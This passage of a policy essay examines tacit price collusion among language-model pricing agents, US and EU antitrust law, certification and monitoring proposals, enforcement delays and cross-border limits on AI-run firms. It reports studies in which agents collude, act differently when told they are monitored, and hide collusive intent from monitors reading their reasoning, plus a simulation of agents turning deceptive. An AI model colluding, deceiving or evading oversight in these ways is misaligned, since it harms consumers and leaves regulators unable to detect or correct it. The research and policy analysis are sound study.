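Mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's experiments, mixed markets were on average about as collusive as those where every seller used the same model. Gemini sellers opened at high prices, and mixed markets that included them were more collusive than their component models were in single-model markets, while mixed markets with Claude sellers were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also found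 much stronger collusion among four Claude or Gemini sellers than Keppo and colleagues found among four DeepSeek agents, so the number of sellers alone does not determine how much they collude.

The way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could hold prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price each round. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a set of prices and the probability of charging each, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other.

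Telling agents not to collude has worked poorly so far. In the certification paper's main experiment, a small DeepSeek model told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. When the researchers also told it to avoid collusion, its average price rose to $1.90 and its profit fell. A newer model, GPT-5.4, followed such instructions better. Garra found that a written warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them.

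Penalties reduced collusion more reliably than a written ban did. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs each, in markets where two agents choose how much to produce and can collude by each leaving one product to the other. Without any rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban brought no reliable improvement. Under the third set, a public document listed the forbidden patterns and the penalty for each, one program looked for those patterns in the market's results, and another applied the penalties and logged them. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. In Garra's tests, a charge that rose with the expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and an extra seller that priced at random pushed them lower still.

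### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a plaintiff must show something like a "meeting of minds". Similar prices are not enough, because each seller may have responded independently to the same conditions. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would make no sense for a company competing on its own. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

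EU law is wider because it also forbids concerted practices, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never reach an agreement. In a Lithuanian case, the operator of an online booking system told travel agencies in a message that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume that an agency had joined a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from it. According to Mayer Brown, a senior European Commission official confirmed in March 2026 that a large-scale exercise on pricing algorithms was under way, and stressed that officials need not prove a formal agreement.

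Even so, the Court has long allowed companies to adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct, provided they have no direct or indirect contact with those rivals. An agent that reads a rival's public price and matches it seems to be only adapting in this way.

### Hotels and landlords that shared software

American courts have tested these rules on hotels that bought pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The software recommends room rates, and Cendyn claimed in its marketing that hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations.

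In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over the hotels' use of Cendyn's pricing software. They did not claim that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. Their remaining claim rested only on the licences that each hotel had bought, over about a decade. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025 that several competitors may buy the same software, even if prices then rise, because nothing in the licences limited how the hotels competed. It added that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed to follow a third party's recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

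In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels claimed that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, and that Cendyn's software used them to advise the others. They also claimed that Cendyn discouraged hotels from overriding its recommendations and scored them on how often they did so. In 2022 the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them, although casinos usually want to fill their rooms to bring in gamblers. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it on 29 July 2026.

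The ruling allows the case to continue but decides none of the facts. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) notes that the court did not find the software unlawful or determine how it worked. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a possible conflict with the Ninth Circuit that the Supreme Court might have to resolve, but the difference between the two complaints explains most of the apparent conflict. Holland & Knight (2026) describes an emerging consensus that such claims can survive if the plaintiffs say the software pooled competitors' private data, and fail if they do not. Handing over the data may not be decisive. According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels*, the key questions are how the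 supplier uses the data and whether each company knew that its data shaped its rivals' recommendations.

The Justice Department relied on the same idea when it sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In a proposed settlement of November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least 12 months old. Mayer Brown also reports that nine states reached a $7 million settlement with a national property manager. Experiments by Keppo and colleagues give some support to limits on data, because unequal access to data weakened collusion. But the data in those experiments were rivals' past prices, which anyone can see in many markets.

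State legislators have gone somewhat further. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from pressuring others to adopt the price it recommends. The law also reduces what plaintiffs must allege at the start of a case. New York restricts software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them.

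### Why independent agents fall outside these rules

Suppose four AI-run shops in a town sell similar candles, and each shop's agent reads the others' public prices every hour. One agent raises its price a little, and the others follow. After a few weeks, all four charge close to the monopoly price.

A plaintiff could not use the theory that revived the Atlantic City case, because the shops pool no private data. If all four agents run on the same model, the case looks like *Gibson*, in which competitors chose the same supplier. Refusing to cut prices is also no sign of a conspiracy when a cut would bring retaliation, since each shop is serving its own interest. If one agent writes in its notes that it will match any cut within the hour, that is still one company's plan, not a promise to another. California's law might count the model as a shared algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have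 to prove a conspiracy or pressure.

Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes how federal officials have tried to broaden the rule by arguing that one company can invite its competitors to act together, and that the competitors can accept by signing up with the same software supplier. The four shops received no such invitation.

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, claiming among other things that the company had used an algorithm to raise prices on products where it predicted that other shops would follow. The commission called this an unfair method of competition, an offence under the FTC Act that can apply to one company acting alone. If the claim succeeds, officials might bring a similar one against a company that deliberately set up its agent to lead prices upwards. The argument would fit less well if the company had only told its agent to make a profit.

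### The proposal to certify agents

The certification paper proposes dealing with this gap before an agent enters the market. A company that wanted an AI reasoning agent to set prices or production would first have to show that the agent competes in simulated situations like those it would face. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

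The proposal tests behaviour because the agents' written reasoning proved a poor guide to it. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a DeepSeek model to make it more or less collusive. Its profits ranged from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way from that level to the monopoly level. A second copy of the model read the agent's reasoning and put the probability of collusion at between 32% and 34% throughout. None of seven models used as judges could track the change. An investigator who read the agents' reasoning might therefore find nothing incriminating even when customers were paying far too much.

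The main objection to banning tacit collusion by pricing agents is that humans may lawfully do the same thing. A petrol station owner who watches the price across the road and matches it breaks no law, so the ban would hold machines to a stricter standard. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is difficult, unstable and hard to prove, and that agents remove the difficulty.

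The reply is persuasive where agents are better at it, but it leaves out another reason for tolerance. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a company to ignore its rivals' prices when setting its own. Certification partly avoids this problem, because an agent's designer can change how it responds to rivals before it sets any real prices. Adjusting the internal activity of the researchers' model brought its average price down to $1.49, close to the competitive $1.47.

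It is harder to decide what a certificate should cover. Lee's results suggest that the same model can compete in one mixture of sellers and collude in another, and Bichler and colleagues show that the data an agent sees can change the outcome. A certificate for a model would therefore be nearly worthless, and a certificate for each shop's setup would lapse whenever the shop, or perhaps a rival, changed its agent. Agents might also behave better when they know they are being tested. In the certification paper, the model captured 28% of the possible gain when told it would be monitored and 44% otherwise, although the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Continuous monitoring with penalties, of the kind Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, would avoid some of these problems, but someone would have to watch every market.

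### How small firms could gain a large share together

Tacit collusion can help firms grow faster without giving any of them a large market share. In Lee's example, four sellers earn about 2.5 times as much when they collude as when they compete, yet each keeps a quarter of the sales, below the 40% share at which the European Commission begins to expect dominance. The sellers do not merge, and control tests would treat them as separate firms if they were separately owned.

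Suppose the four sellers together hold 0.1% of the economy, earn 8% a year on their capital when they compete and 20% when they collude, and reinvest everything. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, their combined share would take about 146 years to reach half at the lower return and about 45 at the higher one. If the sellers were equal in size, a cap on each firm's assets would bind only when the group's total assets were four times the cap.

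But like the firm that won the candle market on price, the sellers would have to reinvest their profits in other goods. They would need to collude again in each new market, and their high prices would attract newcomers. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, adding a fifth seller nearly ended collusion. A newcomer's agent might learn to collude too, but a newcomer with few customers to lose has more reason to cut its price.

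Human-run firms would also benefit from collusion among agents. If three agents hold the price of candles at $1.93, a human shopkeeper who charges $1.85 may do better than any of them. Lee found the same pattern among models in mixed markets. Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, because its rivals priced a few cents below it and it retaliated against only about one in five new cuts. Collusion would therefore raise the AI-run share of the economy only if AI-run firms already made up most of the market, or kept more of the gain than their human-run rivals.

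### What would settle the question

The experiments show that some agents can collude in a simple market, but nobody yet knows how often agents built on language models collude in real markets. Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using these agents for pricing so recently that there isn't enough public data yet.

Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. They could not observe adoption directly, so they inferred it from changes in how stations set their prices. With a register of which shops use which agents, researchers could make the same comparison more precisely. They could separate shops whose software pools private data from shops whose agents see only public prices, and track both groups as their models change.

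The theory that courts now accept would cover most of the harm if margins rose only where software pooled private data, but it would miss a large part if margins rose just as much where independent agents read public prices. Researchers could then test for retaliation by having one cooperating shop cut its price for a week. If its rivals cut theirs and later returned to the old level together, tacit collusion would be a much better explanation than rising costs.

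## Whether enforcement can keep pace with growth

Proving that pricing agents collude, or that a firm shuts out its rivals, can take years, and the firms keep growing in the meantime. Over a five-year case, a firm that gains on the rest of the economy at d = 0.1 would multiply its odds by about 1.65, and one at d = 0.5 would multiply them by about 12. To keep a firm from overshooting a size limit by more than 10%, officials would have to act within about 70 days at d = 0.5 and about 17 days at d = 2.

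### How quickly an AI company has grown

AI-run firms have not yet grown enough to show what d might be. AI developers are the nearest proxy, and Anthropic has published detailed figures. Its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but humans run the company, and its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote. Its growth is also not organic, because it has relied heavily on investors' money. That growth is evidence only of how fast a company's revenue can rise.

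AI companies often quote a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm InterCapital. Willison (2026) collected the company's later announcements, which put the run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in April 2026 and over $47 billion in May. The run rate doubled about every three months from the end of 2024 to May 2026.

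Growth has since slowed. The run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Since May it has grown at a pace that would double it about every seven months. The company's accounts are consistent with these claims. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

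### How long cases take

The table shows how many times a company's revenue would double during each procedure at those two rates. Mondaq is the source for the hospital merger and the Corteva case.

| Procedure | Start | End | Months | Doublings, one every 3 months | Doublings, one every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioHealth's purchase of a rival hospital | Announced November 2025 | Dropped, with a new buyer by September 2026 | Under 10 | 3 | 1 |
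| Google advertising technology | Suit, January 2023 | Remedy decision, September 2026 | 43 | 14 | 6 |
| FTC v. Corteva (pesticide rebates) | Suit, September 2022 | Settlement, September 2026 | 48 | 16 | 7 |
| Google search | Suit, October 2020 | Remedy decision, September 2025 | 58 | 19 | 8 |
| FTC v. Meta | Suit, December 2020 | Judgment for Meta, November 2025 | 59 | 20 | 8 |
| EU Google Shopping | Formal proceedings, November 2010 | Decision and fine, June 2017 | 79 | 26 | 11 |

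If the faster rate continued, Anthropic's revenue would grow from $81 billion to more than world GDP, which Mint puts at $118 trillion, in about two years and eight months. A case begun at the same time and lasting as long as the one over Google's advertising technology would still have almost a year to run, and by its end the revenue would be about 11 times world GDP. Ordinary limits such as customers' budgets would slow growth long before then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reported that Anthropic's own target is far lower, at $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, which implies a doubling time of well over a year.

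The slower rate is the more useful warning because it does not imply spending more than the world produces. Six doublings would take $81 billion to about $5 trillion, or 4% of world GDP. Growth that large is very unlikely.

Delay does much less harm in a merger review than in a monopolisation case. Merging companies have to wait for the result, so they have a reason to hurry. A company accused of monopolisation keeps trading during the case, so the longer the case takes, the more profit it has to reinvest.

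Even the final dates in the table understate the wait. In the advertising case, the judge took 27 months to rule on liability. Lawyers gave closing arguments on remedies in November 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, and the decision came more than nine months later. The two sides then had 30 days to propose a final judgment, which takes effect 60 days after the court enters it. Google also plans to appeal the liability ruling, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. In the Google Shopping case, appeals ended in September 2024, almost 14 years after the European Commission opened proceedings.

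Slow courts also affect which remedies judges choose. An order to sell Google's ad exchange would almost certainly have been suspended during an appeal, possibly for years, while rules on conduct could start to work within a year, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*. American agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

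The problem is somewhat smaller than the length of lawsuits suggests, because a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before it ends. The Department of Justice says that Google's executives repeatedly offered new concessions while testifying about remedies, and that the company offered more after the trial. The department has an interest in saying so, but its account is plausible. But none of those concessions limited Google's growth. The share price of its parent company, Alphabet, rose by 45% in the year after the search remedy.

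### Powers that work within days

Regulators in other fields act much faster.

| Power | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | US exchanges pause when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day | Immediate, for 15 minutes |
| Asset freeze | Banks must freeze the money of anyone the US Treasury puts on its main sanctions list | Immediate |
| Bank closure | California closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 | One day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion |
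| Grounding | The US aviation regulator grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft in January 2024 | One day after a panel blew out in flight |
| Licence suspension | California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in October 2023 | 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian |
| Interim measures | The European Commission ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop using certain contract terms in October 2019 | Under four months after it opened the case |

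Three features explain most of this speed. The company usually needs something that officials or banks can withhold, such as a licence or access to its account. It often has to report to the regulator already, so officials start with some information. The law also lets them stop an activity before hearing the company's arguments. Interim measures are the slowest because competition officials normally have only this third advantage. The Commission must also show urgency and a risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition, and before Broadcom it had not ordered such measures for 18 years.

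Cruise is the closest precedent for AI agents, since its cars were AI systems acting in the world. California could suspend its permits without winning a lawsuit, and did so partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about an accident. An AI-run retailer needs local permits to open a shop, but nobody can suspend them on the grounds that the firm has grown too large. A licence that tied the firm's permitted size to its record would fill that gap.

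Regulators do not always act promptly, even when they already have the power to do so. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve took 17 months to cap Wells Fargo's assets after the scandal over its unauthorised accounts became public. A firm with d = 0.5 would double its odds in that time.

All the fast powers in the table respond to visible events, such as a crash or a bank run. Steady growth involves no such event, so a law would have to create a trigger by setting a limit and requiring frequent reports. If firms reported their size monthly instead of yearly, the most a firm could grow between reports would fall from 65% to 4% at d = 0.5, and from about 640% to 18% at d = 2.

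### Rules that software enforces

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. The suit concerned incidents that included the July attack on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues argue that law for AI agents has to operate at the moment of each act, because courts act slowly and only after the event.

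Like the A-corp, their proposal starts with a registry that shows who answers for each agent. It would then work roughly as follows:

1. A legal document in machine-readable form, tied to the agent by cryptography, sets out what the agent may do. It can also refer to the laws in force at the time of the act.
2. When the agent tries to act, software checks the act against the document and records the outcome.
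3. The person responsible can withdraw the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

The software can refuse an order above an agent's spending limit just by comparing two numbers. Blycha and colleagues also allow for clauses that software has to interpret. But interpreting a clause in a fraction of a second would not settle whether a firm is dominant, and so whether it may demand exclusive contracts. The Commission can take years to investigate that question. Automatic enforcement therefore suits spending limits, taxes and size caps better than the law on monopolisation.

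Software would not fully enforce even a $10 billion cap on a firm's assets. It can refuse a purchase that would take the firm from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion, but if the firm's land rises in value by the same amount, there is no transaction to stop.

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, goes further and proposes a whole economy of agents on a blockchain. One set of programs would write the rules for a task, another would do the task and a third would judge the result. Agents would deposit tokens and lose them if they broke the rules, and a progressive tax would discourage any agent from dominating. This comes close to an automatic version of the size-based wealth tax. But the tax could reach only wealth that the system records, so a firm could avoid it by holding warehouses or ordinary bank deposits.

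Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than the honest ones, which is a reason to want fast penalties. The simulation is weak evidence about real markets, and Ruan's paper has not been peer reviewed. Its main case study is a design for settling cross-border payments, not a trial. Ruan also works for the foundation behind the token that the system would use.

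Neither proposal has been shown to work at scale. Blycha and colleagues say their framework is limited by participants outside it, and they leave a formal threat model (an account of how attackers might defeat the framework) and empirical validation as open questions. An agent that trades with unregistered partners avoids the check unless the law makes registration a condition of doing business. An agent good enough at business to grow faster than the economy might also be good at finding orders that pass the software's checks but defeat the rule's purpose, such as one large purchase split among several companies.

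The closest thing to a test is the *Institutional AI* experiment, in which automatic penalties sharply reduced collusion, but its agents were confined to a single market.

### Whether advance rules escape the delay

Sceptics who expect AI-run firms to outlast their regulators can point out that writing a rule also takes time. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024. Those 39 months are nearly as long as the case over Google's advertising technology.

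Defenders of advance rules reply that this delay occurs only once, and can occur before anyone has done harm. The Commission opened its first investigations under the Act in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later, in April 2025. In Google Shopping, where it had to establish dominance and harm to competition, it took 79 months to reach a decision. At d = 0.5, a firm's odds would rise about 1.7-fold in 13 months and 27-fold in 79 months.

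This reply is stronger than the claim that rules always lag, but it depends on legislators acting while AI-run firms are small and choosing a measure that stays relevant. Merger control and bank capital rules have lasted for decades because companies still buy one another and banks still borrow, but a threshold for the computing power used to train a model could become obsolete within a few years. Thirteen months is far more than the 70 days that would keep an overshoot below 10%, so an advance rule needs a standing power to stop growth as well as a fine at the end.

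### Errors made at speed

Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as a case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. From 2015 the government used software to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The software often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, and claimed benefits only in the second, would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it conceded that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

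Robodebt was a rule that software enforced. Its speed let the same mistake reach hundreds of thousands of people before the courts could correct it. Adding legal checks to software would help only if they apply the law correctly.

Even accurate checks can stop more lawful transactions than unlawful ones when violations are rare. Suppose software examines a million transactions a day, of which 100 break the rules. If it catches 99% of the violations and wrongly stops 0.1% of the lawful transactions, it will stop 99 unlawful transactions and about 1,000 lawful ones. Firms might also learn to trigger the software against their rivals.

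Such errors do less harm when they are easy to reverse. A wrongful 15-minute trading halt does little damage, while a wrongful bank closure may be permanent. A temporary freeze on growth is much more like the trading halt. At d = 0.5, a firm barred for 30 days from growing faster than the economy would end up about 4% smaller than it otherwise would have, and it could keep serving its customers. Regulators could therefore accept more mistakes in imposing a short freeze than in closing a firm or seizing its assets, provided that the freeze expired unless they justified it.

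### What would settle the question

Researchers first need to measure d for AI-run firms, separating growth funded by reinvested profit from growth funded by investors. If the fastest firms gain at about d = 0.1, ordinary cases may be slow but tolerable. If they gain at d = 0.5 for several years, only rules that require frequent reports and give officials a standing power to stop growth would work in time. At d = 2, officials would have days or weeks to act, and would probably need software to detect a breach.

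Regulators could test enforcement software before AI-run firms exist. They could give AI agents simulated businesses under a size limit and pay a separate team to help the agents evade it. They should record how far the firms exceeded the limit, how many lawful transactions the software blocked, and how long wrongly frozen firms waited for release. Running the same test with human officials, who would use monthly reports and a temporary freeze, would show whether software improves on the methods that already work for banks and aircraft.

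## Whether rules hold across borders and against agents no one owns

A power to freeze a firm's growth within days works only on firms the regulator can reach. An AI-run firm might use regulatory arbitrage, registering in a country with no size limit. An agent that held its own cryptocurrency and had no owner a court could find might be beyond the reach of regulators in any country.

### What an agent can move and what it cannot

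An AI-run firm can leave a country much more easily than a manufacturer can. Sending a 500-gigabyte model abroad takes a little over an hour on a one-gigabit connection, and in many countries an owner can form a company within days. A chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build. A firm that rents its model needs to take only its records and its agents' instructions, because it can log in from anywhere.

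The rest of the business is harder to move because the agents have to run in a data centre. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips inside them. The United States restricts the sale of such chips to China even when a foreign factory makes them, on the grounds that the factory uses American technology. But the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

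The firm also needs a bank to pay landlords, employees and most suppliers. Large dollar payments usually pass through American banks, which gives the United States power over companies based elsewhere. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, although French officials insisted that it had broken no European law.

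Customers are the hardest part of a business to move. A candle retailer that moves its registered office from Berlin to Buenos Aires still has to deliver to its customers in Berlin. So a rule that applies to every firm selling in Germany would be harder to escape than one that applies only to German companies.

### Where common rules held

Bank regulators faced this cross-border problem in the 1980s, when Japanese banks held less capital than American and British ones and could lend more cheaply. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Japan joined the talks, and in 1988 the Basel Committee, which then represented a dozen countries, adopted a minimum capital ratio of 8%.

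The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and ran much of its business from London, so no single authority saw the whole group. Regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991 after finding a huge fraud. Congress then generally barred foreign banks from opening American branches unless a supervisor at home oversaw the entire group. Under a similar rule, a country could refuse entry to an AI-run firm whose home country does not supervise its companies as one group.

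The Basel Committee cannot force its members to comply. In 2014 its assessors found that the EU's rules departed materially from the standard. American regulators proposed their version of the Committee's 2017 reforms in 2023. A year later, after banks campaigned against the proposal, they said they would rewrite it. Some lending has also moved to private credit funds, which the bank rules do not cover.

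The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standard for banks' identity checks, cannot fine a country either. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a shorter list of those it wants others to treat as high-risk. Banks elsewhere respond by asking more questions and charging more. A 2021 study by Kida and Paetzold for the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates joined the list in 2022 and left it in 2024 after stepping up fines and prosecutions.

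The lists change laws more than they change practice, as the shell-company experiment suggested. They have also had less effect on cryptocurrency regulation so far. In 2025 the task force found that only about 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed were largely compliant with its cryptocurrency standard.

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, does not need every country to take part. It applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and aims for a tax rate of at least 15% in every country where they earn profits. If a group earns $1 billion in a haven that taxes it at 3%, its home country can collect the missing 12%, or $120 million. If the home country does not, other countries where the group operates can. This gives the haven a reason to collect the money itself.

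The tax's main exemption covers a percentage of a group's local payroll and equipment. An AI-run firm would gain little from it because the firm would have no staff and would rent its computers by the hour.

The agreement had withstood the holdouts it was designed to handle, but in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with parents in America, the largest economy, from both of those top-up charges. The Trump administration had opposed the tax, and Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it. American groups still owe any 15% tax that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders, as well as America's own minimum tax on foreign profits. But the American tax averages high-tax and low-tax countries together, so these groups still have some reason to use a haven.

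Shipping had weak rules the longest. Owners can register a ship in a country they have no connection to, a practice known as flying a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now account for nearly half of the world's shipping capacity. Many owners originally chose such flags to avoid taxes, crewing rules and inspections.

Port countries responded by inspecting ships themselves. Under a 1982 agreement, European authorities share the results, detain unsafe ships whatever their flag, and publish lists rating flags on their records. The big open registries improved, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have done well on those lists. But inspection works only on ships that need those ports. A "shadow fleet" of old tankers, some under false flags, carries Russian oil to buyers elsewhere, and by late 2025 the EU had imposed sanctions on more than 500 of them.

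| Regime | What a holdout risks | Main leak |
|---|---|---|
| Basel bank standards | Access to large banking markets | Lending by funds that are not banks |
| Money-laundering lists | Cheap dealings with foreign banks | Laws that officials do not enforce |
| Global minimum tax | Other countries collect the missing tax | Exemption for American groups |
| Port inspection of ships | Detention in ports that inspect | Ships that use other ports |

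### Rules that apply to whoever sells

Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp registered in Delaware to trade in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. They want countries to recognise each other's A-corps that meet minimum standards. They admit that agreement would be slow, but think that if the major economies acted alone, others would have strong reasons to follow.

Shipping offers some evidence that a country can impose rules on foreign firms that want access to its market. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the United States required tankers in its waters to have double hulls, whatever their flag. International regulators adopted a similar rule two years later, because few owners wanted a tanker that could not call at American ports. The EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act also cover foreign companies that serve European customers, and most of the "gatekeepers" the EU has designated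 are American.

The reach of such rules depends on how much of the world economy the participating countries represent. Let m be their share of it, and suppose each of them limits any AI-run firm to a share c of its own economy. If nobody else limits the firm, the most it can hold worldwide is

mc + (1 − m)

The United States, the EU and China together produce about 60% of world output. If all three limited a firm to 1% of their output, the firm's share of world output could still reach 0.6 × 1% + 40%, or 40.6%. If only the EU did so, with about 17% of world output, the ceiling would be about 83%. These are extreme cases, since the firm would have to take over every other economy, but they show that strict rules in one large market protect that market and do little to limit the firm's share of world output.

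Market-access rules also fail against a firm that has nothing in the country to lose. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Privacy regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. The company had no European office and disputed the regulators' authority, and as of late 2025 it did not appear to have paid.

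A powerful country can also press others to drop rules that affect its firms. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that tried to cap an American or Chinese AI-run firm could expect similar pressure.

### Argentina's plan for automated companies

Argentina has come closest to offering a company form for AI-run firms. The government sent Congress a general reform of company law on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would create the "automated company", which algorithms or AI agents could operate without employees. It would also let shareholders choose foreign law for their internal disputes and stop public registries from restricting anything the law allows. El Cronista's *Reforma clave* reports that the deregulation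 minister, Federico Sturzenegger, cited Dubai and Ireland as models. Ireland became a base for foreign companies partly through its tax regime.

This is the competition for company registrations that LoPucki predicted. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI corporations would become experts in legal loopholes and regulatory arbitrage, and that prison, which deters human executives, would not deter an AI. The president's office (Presidencia de la Nación) replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a legal framework for such companies seemed a necessary part of the future, and that Harari himself had praised limited liability as an invention.

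Even the original text of Argentina's bill, which allowed a company to have no shareholders, required a human to answer for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found the text would also have allowed boards made up of AI agents.

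A former head of the company registry objected in a Senate committee on 11 August that the bill would help owners escape liability, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. The head of the country's financial-intelligence unit defended the bill as a response to the demands of the Financial Action Task Force, so the task force's grey list influenced the debate even though the government campaigns against regulation.

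Eight days later the government backed down and agreed that every automated company must name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). In October Sturzenegger said that humans would supervise these companies while AI operated them, and that Congress had reached a consensus on this, according to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026).

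Argentina's Congress has not passed the companies reform bill. On 30 November President Javier Milei called a special session for December, but the 11 agenda topics listed in *Extraordinarias* (2026) and El Día Online's *Sesiones extraordinarias en diciembre* do not include the bill. Unless he adds it, Congress cannot take it up again before its ordinary session opens in March 2027. No other country appears to have a company form designed for AI-run firms, although an owner almost anywhere can let agents run an ordinary company.

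### What the United States and China are discussing

Any worldwide limit would need to include the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers. Their presidents agreed on an AI alert system in September 2026. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a dialogue on "superintelligence" that a summit in Shenzhen would advance. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

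The US-China AI dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Just before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

None of the subjects Bessent described concerns the size, capital or ownership of AI-run firms. An incident channel might help after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but no one would have reason to use it to report a firm that was growing steadily and legally. The Basel Committee also began in 1974 as a forum where supervisors exchanged information, and it agreed on a capital ratio 14 years later. A firm gaining at d = 0.5 would multiply its odds about 1,100-fold in those 14 years.

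### Who answers for a DAO

Everything above assumes that a firm has an owner somewhere, which may not hold for a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO is a group that holds and spends money through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, often without giving a name.

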